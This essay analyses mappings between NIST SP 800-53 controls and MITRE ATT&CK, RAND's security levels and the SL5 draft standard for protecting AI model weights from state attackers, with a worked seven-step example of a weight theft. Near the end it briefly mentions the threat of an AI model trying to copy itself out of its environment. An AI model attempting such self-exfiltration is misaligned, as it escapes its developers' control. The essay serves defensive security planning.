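These scores measure agreement with CTID's table, which records analysts' judgments and not test results, so they are not good evidence that a tool picks controls that work. If 20 of every 100 entries were wrong, a tool that copied all 100 would get a perfect score, while one that left out only the 20 wrong entries would have a recall of 80%. Any tool that repeated CTID's doubtful entry for IA-2 and Double File Extension would have that entry counted as correct.

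The Korean system's results include an example of the opposite error. Its five highest-scoring pairs outside CTID's table link two enhancements of SI-7, on protecting firmware and checking the startup process, to techniques that tamper with firmware or startup. These pairs look correct and are more specific than most of CTID's entries, but the comparison counts them as mistakes because CTID doesn't map enhancements. The researchers recognize that some pairs outside the table may be valid and propose having experts review them.

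Tests of language models on ATT&CK's own mitigations have the same problem, because ATT&CK has been public for years and a model may remember which mitigations belong to which technique. *Minerva* (2026) includes a task in which a model reads a short attack scenario and names the relevant mitigations, and both the scenarios and the answers come from ATT&CK. AthenaBench, a test that *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes, also asks for ATT&CK mitigations, and GPT models wrote most of its scenarios with some human involvement. Remembering the mitigations is useful for answering questions about ATT&CK, but it doesn't show that the model can judge a new pair.

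It is better to compare a model with people who have judged the pairs independently. Before choosing GPT-4o-mini, Hamer's team had two authors independently judge 150 pairs and settle their differences, and the model gave the same answer for 82%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if the two accepted 15% of the pairs, about the share the model accepted overall, a model that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 85% of the time. Kappa would be more informative. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and running a current one on the same 150 pairs would cost little.

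Some builders of mappings between other catalogs have looked for outside checks. *AspisAI* (2026) acknowledges that testing one author's framework against the same author's answers is circular, and compares seven of its mappings with NIST's official references. Four matched exactly, though seven is a very small sample. *AppSec Core* (2026), whose mappings one person both made and reviewed, compares how well its mappings agree with the references and with a random shuffle of them. This comparison would expose a tool that succeeds by always recommending SI-4, because SI-4 would match almost as often after the shuffle.

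### CTID's plan to update mappings with AI

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has a strong reason to automate this work. It promised in *Good Work Becomes Better Work* (2024) to keep all its mappings up to date "in perpetuity", but the SP 800-53 table still went out of date.

In February, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) described the next attempt, a project called Mappings Omnibus 2026 that is to develop an "AI-enabled process" for updating the collection to ATT&CK 18. Mappings updated to that version would now be two releases behind.

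A language model could help a lot with this by rereading every changed technique in an afternoon and writing a reason for each entry. But Sundar doesn't explain how CTID will check the output. If CTID scores the new process against its old table, a model that preserves the old mistakes will look better than one that corrects them. CTID could instead give two analysts a random sample of pairs, including pairs the model rejected, and have them judge each pair without seeing the model's answers. It could then compare how often the model agrees with the analysts to how often they agree with each other, which would show how well any tool could be expected to do.

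Sundar also announces a new mapping of the CIS Controls to ATT&CK. CIS already has its own, so there would be two separately made mappings of the same catalog, which could be compared without translating between different lists of controls. If both teams published their mappings for the same versions, anyone could calculate how often the mappings agree.

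## How baselines for AI developers have been written so far

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, and NIST are already adapting SP 800-53 to AI, so an AI developer that needs a list of required controls does not have to build one from a mapping. The Task Force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is for companies that expect attacks by the most capable states. To choose controls, the Task Force began with a security goal that RAND, an American research organization, had defined two years earlier, and NIST began with its own list of attacks on machine learning; neither looked up ATT&CK techniques.

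### RAND's attack vectors

RAND (2024) examined what it would take to stop attackers from stealing the weights of the most advanced models. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of companies that develop such models. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights and copy them out:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the vendor does not know about |
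| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training a copy on the model's outputs |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
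| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND listed most of the vectors because it found evidence of successful real attacks. It also accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Readers can't check that testimony, but without it the list would leave out some methods that only states use.

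RAND says that both ATT&CK and ATLAS (MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems) influenced the structure of its list. It chose not to organize the list by either one because it wanted to focus on theft of weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry.

These reasons concern focus and clarity, but another of RAND's arguments counts against relying on ATT&CK for this purpose. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. An analysis based only on detected attacks would therefore underestimate what such attackers can do, and ATT&CK has this weakness because it relies on reported intrusions.

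### How RAND got from vectors to measures

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably resist the matching class, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, basic access control |
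| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation of stored weights |

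To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND took four steps:

1. Experts scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).
2. RAND collected possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and the experts.
3. It placed each measure against a particular vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector.
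4. It revised the levels in several rounds of consultation.

If the experts scored wiretapping at 1 for the three weakest attacker classes, 3 for the fourth and 5 for the fifth, measures against it would first appear at SL4. In their actual scores, the experts rated eight of the 38 vectors as likely infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for one or both of the others.

The scores estimate whether an attack would work against an average tech company with roughly SL1 protection, so they help show when a defense becomes necessary. They don't measure whether a particular defense would stop the attack. RAND relied on its sources and experts to judge that, much as CTID relies on its analysts.

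In the fourth step, the experts also changed the result by considering factors the rule couldn't account for, such as how measures interact and how many independent layers of defense a system needs. RAND set the number of layers at two for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. It describes the levels as informed by expert insight and not directly implied by the earlier steps, so a company couldn't reproduce them from the vectors and scores alone.

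RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts therefore disagreed most about the attackers that public records cover worst. RAND calls its levels a starting point, not a complete standard, and wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

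### The SL5 overlay

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Its goal is broader than RAND's because it covers the integrity and availability of models as well as theft, and protects research secrets, model inputs and model outputs.

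The starting point is Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. An earlier web tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, lists four layers in IL6: FedRAMP's high baseline, the rules for national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP. If two layers conflict, the later one in this list applies.

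Version 0.1 of the baseline includes only measures that a company must begin years in advance, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues postponed the detailed mapping from IL6 until later versions. They chose the controls through nine months of workshops and research with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The participants worked in five groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

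The result has 43 entries in ten of the 20 control families:

| Control family | Entries | Example of what SL5 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Access Control (AC) | 4 | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights |
| Configuration Management (CM) | 1 | Only approved code runs where it can reach weights |
| Identification and Authentication (IA) | 1 | AI chips verify one another before exchanging data |
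| Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) | 3 | Entrances with two interlocking doors |
| Program Management (PM) | 1 | Closer monitoring of staff with more sensitive access |
| Personnel Security (PS) | 3 | A sensitivity level for every job |
| System and Services Acquisition (SA) | 5 | Contracts that specify security features in AI chips |
| Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) | 9 | Protection of AI chips against tampering |
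| System and Communications Protection (SC) | 11 | A physical limit on data leaving the most protected network |
| System and Information Integrity (SI) | 5 | AI chips reject unsigned code |

Twenty-one of the 43 entries are control enhancements. All the entries come from SP 800-53 except SR-13 (Supplier Inventory), which comes from NIST's supply chain guide, SP 800-161.

The list omits some controls that Thiergart and colleagues may still consider important. One is IA-2(1), multi-factor login for administrators, which any of NIST's baselines would already supply. The list also omits Audit and Accountability, the family for logs, although the guidance for other controls calls for logging. A company that implemented only the 43 entries would have no general requirement to patch its software, even though it would have guarded buildings and custom chips.

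Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's wording, add guidance, and fill in some of the blanks. This changes some controls a lot. SI-3 (Malicious Code Protection) normally covers threats such as viruses, but in the overlay it also covers poisoned training data and jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions). But ten entries begin with an instruction for the company to apply SP 800-161, and several add little beyond a summary of that guide's recommendations.

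The standard also has a chapter on buildings, because SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for requirements as detailed as soundproofing and radio shielding. The chapter draws on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. Thiergart and colleagues replace "classified information" with protected models and secrets, and let the company's chief security officer approve the site. They leave open whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

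### Weight enclaves

The design centers on the weight enclave, a separate network for the weights and the systems that must read them directly, such as those that train and run the model. It sits inside a larger SL5 network with no internet connection. SC-7(21), an enhancement on isolating parts of a system, requires the enclave. Each enclave must stay within a single building complex, and no network may link two enclaves directly.

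NIST's text for CM-7(5) requires the organization to block all software that is not on an approved list. The overlay adds that code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, and it bans interactive coding there. Researchers and AI models doing research can still try out code quickly, but only in confined environments in the larger network.

The third control, SC-7(10), requires the organization to prevent data theft and test whether it can. It leaves the method open, so an organization could choose software that looks for suspicious transfers. Thiergart and colleagues instead require hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the enclave. They also call for monitoring, but the limit should hold even if nobody notices the theft.

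They do not set a number, but it is easy to estimate one:

maximum rate = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable copying time

For one terabyte of weights and a copying time of two years, the limit is 8 trillion bits ÷ 63 million seconds, or about 127,000 bits per second. An attacker willing to accept a compressed copy would need less time, so the company would have to set a lower limit.

The limit also slows legitimate work. If each token (a word or part of a word) takes up 32 bits, 127,000 bits per second is about 4,000 tokens per second, enough for about 80 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. A company automating its research would probably want many more agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment for a less capable model outside to carry out.

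RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would not hinder legitimate use much, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. The calculation suggests that both sides could be right about different companies, since how much the limits hinder legitimate use depends on how much output a company needs compared with the size of its weights. The standard therefore requires other controls if the weights are not much larger than the outputs.

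The limit works against any theft over the enclave's network connection, however the attacker disguises it, but not against someone carrying out a disk. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks, so the design depends heavily on physical and personnel controls. PE-2(3), for instance, allows only staff with the highest of five sensitivity levels to enter protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

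The limit also doesn't protect research secrets very well, because many are small. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's method to protecting these secrets, with 44 attack vectors and five new security levels. They point out that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Their main defense is compartmentalization, which limits how many people and systems hold a complete insight.

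### Requirements that companies cannot yet meet

Some of the SL5 controls depend on technology that does not exist yet. AC-4(15) requires a company to examine incoming data and block adversarial content, such as training examples that plant a hidden behavior in a model. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so they also require companies to fund research on detection. Until that research succeeds, a company could screen all its data as required and still miss a poisoned file.

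The hardware controls have a similar problem. SC-49 requires AI chips to keep the host computer from reading their memory, even if an attacker controls the host. According to the standard, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for this protection. The manufacturer must include such features before it finalizes the chip's design, so a company can't fix this by changing a setting. This is a good reason to publish these requirements early, even in an incomplete baseline.

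Vetting may require government help, because private companies can't carry out the background checks that governments use for security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private checks can ever be good enough for this threat.

### What part ATT&CK played

The SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) does not mention ATT&CK, and none of its 30 references is to a MITRE publication. Its threat model lists attack types in one sentence: insiders, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side channels (such as electromagnetic leaks) and adversarial inputs. The standard does not break these down into techniques or assign controls to each.

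These baselines give reasons for many controls. For example, SC-29 requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the traffic. A reader can thus start from a control and find the threat it addresses. It is harder to find the controls for a given threat, because a reader who starts with bribery has to search the whole document for relevant controls and can't easily tell whether any are missing.

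ATT&CK had at most a slight, indirect influence. It helped shape the list of attack vectors in RAND's report, which introduced the idea of SL5. IL6 also includes FedRAMP's high baseline, but FedRAMP's ATT&CK scores had little effect on that baseline.

The case for starting from an existing baseline predates both documents. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) compared organizing defenses by function, by stage of development and by attacker technique. They recommended that developers begin with functions, such as governance and insider security, partly because that approach was the most developed. Such broad protections can also help against threats that nobody has listed. But organizing by function makes it harder to set priorities or check which threats the defenses cover, so they also wanted MITRE or an industry body to expand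 ATLAS.

The SL5 draft has that drawback. Its experts may well have considered every important attack, but they have not published a table that would let outsiders check. Its agreement with RAND on measures such as output limits is also weaker support than it looks, because at least three people advised both projects: Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud.

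### NIST's overlays

NIST's project comes closer to deriving controls from attacks. NIST (2026), a January outline for the first overlay, describes three steps:

1. Map the attacks in NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Identify which of these controls the organization should already have, because they are in the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to a particular use of AI.

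The taxonomy is separate from ATT&CK and covers attacks on models and their data, such as poisoning. The overlay lists the attacks that each control addresses. The outline does not explain how NIST judges whether a control helps against an attack.

The first overlay is for organizations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast when machines will need repair or to screen job applicants. NIST works through 11 controls and enhancements as examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay mostly adds advice on applying them to AI. For AC-6 (Least Privilege), NIST suggests giving each training pipeline its own account, with access only to the data it needs. The overlay adds the other six to the baseline. NIST proposes 48 more items for possible inclusion, including penetration testing and automatic voltage controls.

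One of the six additions is SC-7(10), the same enhancement that limits data leaving a weight enclave. NIST uses it mainly against people who extract information about a model or its training data by using the application. NIST assumes that data theft may have less impact during development, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That assumption is probably wrong for a company whose unreleased weights are its most valuable asset. Two baselines that both contain SC-7(10) can therefore require very different defenses.

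The moderate baseline is also too low a starting point for such a company, because its system would be high-impact. NIST says it will reconsider the assumption based on feedback, and its rules allow overlays that don't start from a baseline.

A separate volume for AI developers would be more relevant, but NIST has yet to publish a draft. It planned to release the first two volumes, a general introduction and the predictive AI overlay, by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. The developer volume is fourth in the planned order, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, the newest overlay text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline.

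That page also gives the project's new name, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until an executive order of September 29 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Only the terminology has changed, and the five planned uses still include ordinary predictive systems. NIST offers the overlays as a starting point, and organizations will not have to use them.

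### ATLAS and SP 800-53

ATLAS is organized like ATT&CK. MITRE links ATLAS tactics such as Initial Access to their ATT&CK counterparts, and some techniques, including phishing and the use of valid accounts, appear in both.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) maps ATLAS to SP 800-53 and identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. It defines threats broader than individual techniques, notes a related ATLAS technique for each, and lists controls separately for four parts of a system: its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. CTID's mapping for ATT&CK, by contrast, links individual techniques directly to controls.

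The threat closest to stealing weights is "model exposure". It has 15 different controls across the four parts, including AC-3 (Access Enforcement), AC-6 (Least Privilege) and SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest). The entry also has a written explanation and a note on the risk that remains with the controls in place. For example, Kressel and colleagues warn that academic papers can reveal how a model works, and access controls on the company's systems would not prevent this.

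The entry is still a poor basis for protecting weights from a state attacker. It contains no physical controls and omits SC-7 (Boundary Protection), although its text emphasizes preventing data from leaving. The ATLAS technique listed beside it is Exfiltration via ML Inference API (AML.T0024), in which an attacker learns about a model by querying it. ATLAS's separate technique for exfiltration by ordinary hacking (AML.T0025) better matches copying a file of weights. Kressel and colleagues wrote mainly for people who assess systems that use AI, many of which run a model someone else trained, so weight theft was not their main concern.

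### What AI developers have said

Staff at AI developers have helped with both main documents. RAND interviewed them, and the SL5 standard's acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, among others. Thiergart and colleagues note that being acknowledged does not imply endorsement of everything in the draft, and it does not commit a company to implementing SL5.

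Neither the standard nor RAND's account of its method mentions a developer deriving its controls from ATT&CK. This is weak evidence about what the companies do internally. RAND notes that AI companies develop their own threat models and security strategies and can't responsibly share much of the underlying information. A security team could use ATT&CK every day to plan tests or write detection rules and still choose its required controls another way.

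## A worked attempt to derive a baseline against theft of model weights

No AI developer appears to have published a baseline derived from ATT&CK techniques, but CTID's SP 800-53 table is public, so anyone can try to derive one. A single theft of model weights is enough to show the method, and the result can be compared with NIST's baselines and the SL5 draft.

### One theft in seven steps

Suppose a company keeps 2 terabytes of model weights in cloud storage. An attacker emails one of its engineers a link to a fake login page, and the engineer types in a password. The attacker logs in with it, copies an administrator's credentials from the engineer's machine, and uses those to reach a server that can read the weights. From there the attacker sends the weights out over an encrypted connection, in pieces small enough not to set off an alert.

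The theft is invented, but attackers have done similar things. *Data from Cloud Storage*, by the security company Red Canary, describes how a group called Storm-0501 used AzCopy, Microsoft's transfer tool, to move large amounts of data out of victims' cloud storage. Using an ordinary tool made the theft look like normal work.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has entries for all seven steps in its table for ATT&CK 14.1:

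| What the attacker does | ATT&CK entry | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks an engineer into giving up a password | Phishing (T1566) | 12 |
| Logs in with it | Valid Accounts (T1078) | 25 |
| Copies an administrator's credentials | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | 22 |
| Logs in to a server remotely | SSH (T1021.004) | 15 |
| Reads the weights | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | 33 |
| Sends them out over an encrypted channel | Exfiltration Over Asymmetric Encrypted Non-C2 Protocol (T1048.002) | 23 |
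| Keeps each piece small | Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030) | 7 |

### The 57 controls

The seven lists have 137 entries in total. Many controls appear on several lists, and the union, which counts each control once, has 57:

| Family | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Access Control | 12 | AC-2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 23 |
| System and Communications Protection | 9 | SC-4, 7, 20, 28, 31, 39, 43, 44, 46 |
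| Identification and Authentication | 8 | IA-2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 |
| System and Services Acquisition | 8 | SA-3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11, 15, 17 |
| System and Information Integrity | 8 | SI-2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 |
| Configuration Management | 5 | CM-2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | 3 | CA-3, 7, 8 |
| Supply Chain Risk Management | 2 | SR-4, 6 |
| Contingency Planning | 1 | CP-9 |
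| Risk Assessment | 1 | RA-5 |

This is more than half of the 107 controls that CTID maps to anything, and it comes from about 1% of the techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK. A real company has to defend against many routes to its weights, and each new route can only lengthen the list. A baseline derived this way would probably include nearly all 107 controls, so it would not help a company decide which ones it needs.

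Some of the 57 controls are also hard to connect with the theft. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1530 Data from Cloud Storage* includes IA-6, which requires systems to hide a password on the screen as the user types it. That protects against someone looking over the engineer's shoulder, but not against an attacker who already has the password. It also includes AC-18, on wireless networks, and AC-19, on mobile devices.

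The number of steps that each control covers varies widely:

| Steps covered | Number of controls | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | CM-6, SI-4 |
| 6 | 2 | CA-7, CM-2 |
| 5 | 5 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-4, AC-6, SC-7 |
| 4 | 7 | AC-5, CM-5, CM-7, IA-2, IA-5, SC-28, SI-3 |
| 3 | 3 | AC-16, AC-20, RA-5 |
| 2 | 11 | AC-7, AC-17, CA-3, CM-8, IA-4, SA-8, SI-2, SI-7, SI-10, SI-12, SI-15 |
| 1 | 27 | The rest |

### Shrinking the list to one control

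A company that can't afford 57 controls might look for the fewest that cover all seven steps. Either SI-4 (System Monitoring) or CM-6 (Configuration Settings) would be enough, since each covers all seven on its own.

The result depends partly on the version of the table. An older version from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists only eight controls for phishing, and CM-6 is not among them. But removing the most general controls doesn't make the baseline much longer. Without SI-4 and CM-6, the company needs two controls, such as CA-7 and CM-2. If all four are removed, SC-7 (Boundary Protection) and AC-6 (Least Privilege) are enough, since SC-7 covers five steps and AC-6 covers the other two.

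Requiring more controls per step doesn't help much either. If every step must have at least four, the shortest list has five controls: SI-4, CM-6, CA-7, CM-2 and a fifth such as AC-6. The company would nominally have four layers of defense at every step of the theft, but they would mostly be monitoring and documented settings.

The arithmetic behind these answers is correct, but they treat each entry as a claim that the control is enough to stop the technique. An attacker on this route needs all seven steps, so stopping any one of them would stop the theft. If every entry were such a claim, each of the 57 controls, including the one that hides passwords on the screen, would protect the weights by itself.

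The mapping entries must mean only that a control may help. On a stronger reading, any organization with NIST's low baseline would be safe too, because SI-4 and CM-6 are in all three baselines, as the lookup site STIGViewer shows. Nobody believes that the low baseline stops the theft of valuable data. A list of controls that may help has no natural minimum.

### How the list compares with NIST's baselines

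Of the 57 controls, 32 are in the low baseline that NIST sets out in SP 800-53B, 46 are in the moderate one, and 48 are in the high one. The other nine are in none. The counts for each step are:

| Step | Controls CTID lists | In the low baseline | In the high baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Valid Accounts | 25 | 15 | 24 |
| OS Credential Dumping | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| SSH | 15 | 13 | 15 |
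| Data from Cloud Storage | 33 | 22 | 31 |
| Exfiltration over an encrypted channel | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Data Transfer Size Limits | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Every step of this theft has at least six mapped controls in the low baseline, so both the low and high baselines cover 100% of the steps. The mapping barely distinguishes a baseline meant for limited harm from one meant for catastrophic harm.

This is because the two baselines differ mostly in their enhancements. The low baseline has 149 items, as myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* shows, and the high one has 370. Of the 221 extra items, 164 are enhancements, which CTID doesn't map. For incident response, the compliance software company Secureframe lists seven controls and no enhancements in the low baseline, and eight controls and ten enhancements in the high one.

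The enhancements could matter a great deal for the theft. SI-4 has none in the low baseline and eight in the high one. According to myctrl.tools, AC-2, which covers user account management, is in both baselines, but only the high one includes AC-2(12), under which the company monitors accounts for unusual use. That could catch someone using an engineer's stolen password at three in the morning. The high baseline also adds SC-7(21), the enhancement behind SL5's weight enclaves. A company that derived its list from the mapping would see only AC-2, SI-4 and SC-7, without their enhancements, and could believe that the low-baseline versions satisfied them.

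For a company that already uses the high baseline, the exercise adds nine candidate controls. Three seem well worth considering. SC-44 (Detonation Chambers) opens suspicious attachments and links in an isolated environment before they reach an employee. SC-31 (Covert Channel Analysis) looks for hidden ways to move data out and estimates how much they could carry. AC-23 (Data Mining Protection) is meant to detect and prevent bulk extraction of stored data. The value of the other six (AC-16, IA-9, SC-43, SC-46, SI-15 and SR-4) depends more on how the company has built its systems.

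The gap is much larger in the other direction. The high baseline has 188 controls, not counting enhancements, and the derived list includes only 48 of them. Of the 140 it misses, 62 belong to families that CTID left out. Some of these help directly against the theft. MITRE recommends training users to recognize phishing, and even the low baseline requires security training, but a list derived from CTID's table includes no training controls.

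### How the list compares with SL5

The 43 entries in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues compare with the derived list as follows:

| SL5 entries | Number |
|---|---|
| Controls that are also on the derived list | 8 |
| Enhancements to a control on the derived list | 11 |
| Other entries from families that CTID maps | 16 |
| Entries from families that CTID left out | 7 |
| Entry from another NIST catalog | 1 |

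The derived list and the SL5 draft share eight controls (AC-4, IA-3, SA-4, SA-11, SA-17, SC-7, SI-3 and SR-6), but they seem to include four of them for different reasons. Those four (SA-4, SA-11, SA-17 and SR-6) are on the derived list only because of *T1078 Valid Accounts Mappings* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID). CTID probably included them because ATT&CK advises software developers not to store credentials carelessly. In the SL5 draft, the same four controls are mainly about hardware and its suppliers. SA-11, for instance, includes checking components for counterfeits.

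A different theft would have produced a different list and might have matched more of SL5. But 26 of the 43 entries could never come from CTID's table, whatever techniques the company looked up:

- All 21 enhancements, including two-person approval for operations on weights (AC-3(2)), the limit on data leaving the enclave (SC-7(10)) and all three entries on physical protection.
- Four controls on staff, which cover insider threats, the sensitivity of each job, background checks and access agreements.
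- SR-13, the inventory of suppliers, which isn't in SP 800-53.

The same is true of SL5's rules for buildings, such as the ban on windows unless safety codes require them. These rules have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. The derived list also has no maintenance controls, so a company using only that list would have no rules for a technician who repairs a server holding the weights. The SL5 draft has no maintenance entries either, but it is meant to supplement a baseline that has them.

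The comparison is somewhat unfair to the derived list, because the SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The draft omits 49 of the list's 57 controls, but this is not a flaw in the list, since most of them would come from the existing baselines on which SL5 will build. A fair criticism is that the list lacks much of what distinguishes SL5 from ordinary security against a well-funded attacker.

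### The numbers that no entry supplies

Suppose the company limits how much data can leave the network that holds its weights, as the SL5 draft requires. At 10 gigabytes a day, the 2 terabytes take 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days to copy. Other limits give very different results:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| None, on a connection of 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
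| 1 terabyte a day | 2 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years |

A company in any of these four rows could have AC-4 and SC-7 in place, and CTID's entries would be the same for each. Whether the weights could be stolen over a lunch break or only after several years depends entirely on a number that the mapping doesn't contain.

The limit also slows the last step of the theft in a case that a simple alert would miss. An attacker who splits the weights into 100-megabyte pieces needs to send 20,000 of them, and none would trigger an alert for transfers over 1 gigabyte. The limit applies to the daily total, whatever the size of the pieces, so only 100 of them can get out each day.

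ATT&CK's detection advice also leaves such numbers for the defender to choose. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Cloud Storage Exfiltration Behavior Chain* (2025) describes looking for a spike in access to stored files, followed by a transfer to an outside address. The defender sets the time window, and MITRE gives ten minutes as an example. An attacker who spread 10 gigabytes evenly over a day would send about 69 megabytes every ten minutes, which would probably not look like a spike on a busy network.

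SP 800-53 comes closest to setting a limit in SC-31(2), an enhancement that requires an organization to reduce the capacity of covert channels to a value the organization chooses. CTID doesn't map this enhancement.

It would be unreasonable to expect a general mapping to fill in the blank, because the right limit, as with SL5's weight enclaves, depends on how much output the company needs and how long the attacker is willing to wait.

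Values therefore have to come from whoever writes the baseline or from the company itself. FedRAMP has filled in many blanks for its cloud providers. For example, NIST's AC-6(2) requires people with access to certain security functions to use an ordinary account for other work, and lets the organization decide which functions count. FedRAMP's *Access Control* applies the rule to any security function. The SL5 draft also sets some values, requiring guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is out in the open, and staff with the most sensitive access to have a new background check every 13 months. But Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit on outgoing data as an open question.

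### The argument for deriving a baseline

Someone who thinks that a company can get its required controls from a mapping has to accept something like this argument:

1. ATT&CK contains the techniques that the thief will use.
2. The entries for those techniques are right, so the mapped controls help.
3. The controls are specific enough that a company which meets them gets that help.
4. The mapping considers every kind of control that the company might need.
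5. Therefore, the controls mapped to the expected techniques make an adequate baseline.

The derivation assumes that the attackers' techniques are in ATT&CK. This is reasonable for ordinary criminals, and all seven steps of the example were easy to find there. The assumption is much weaker for the most capable states, because most of their operations never become public, according to RAND's experts. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about attacks with little or no public history. In one, an attacker who controls a server leaks the weights by combining operations, each of which the server's AI chips are allowed to perform. In another, an AI model tries to copy itself out, and the draft doesn't yet have measures specifically for this.

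Most of the entries are right, if an entry means only that the control may help. Few people would dispute that least privilege helps against a stolen account. But some entries, such as the one for IA-6, are doubtful even in that sense, and others are out of date. MITRE last changed *Valid Accounts* (2017) in May 2026, five major releases after the one in the table from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID). The quality of CTID's review also varies. In its mapping of Microsoft 365, CTID says that multi-factor authentication provides "significant/partial/minimal" protection against phishing, which looks like an unfinished template.

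Wrong entries mostly add cost, because they lead a company to implement controls it doesn't need. Missing entries are more dangerous, and no one has measured how many there are.

The weakest premise is that the controls are specific enough, because it fails even for techniques that ATT&CK describes well and CTID maps correctly. IA-2 stops an attacker with a stolen password only if its multi-factor enhancements are in place, and SC-7 stops exfiltration only if the rule for what may leave is strict enough. Better analysts couldn't solve this within CTID's format, because an entry has no place for an enhancement or a parameter value.

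The mapping leaves out physical protection, personnel controls and control enhancements, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense states in its scope rules. The premise that it considers every kind of control is therefore false, and an attacker who bribes a technician to carry a disk out of the building avoids most of the 57 controls. Someone could make the premise true by publishing a mapping that includes the missing controls, but this would take a lot of work and make the lists even longer.

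Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow, because a set of controls can be inadequate even if each of them helps. Someone still has to judge whether the whole set is enough, preferably by attacking it. The table's entries contribute little to that judgment. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's version of CTID's table has a column for the strength of each link, but every link for credential dumping is rated 3.

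### The reply: use the mapping to check a baseline

A supporter of the mapping could accept all of this and answer that nobody should use it to derive a baseline. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says the mapping helps defenders understand how "the controls in use in their environment" relate to attacks, which assumes they already have controls. NIST calls its baselines a starting point for selection. On this view, the company takes its controls from a baseline, then uses the mapping to look for gaps and decide what to do first.

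This reply is right, and it answers most of the objections. A baseline supplies the enhancements and control families that the mapping omits, so the mapping's scope matters much less. An analyst can reject a wrong entry in a few minutes. The mapping also has to support only the modest claim that a control is worth considering for a technique.

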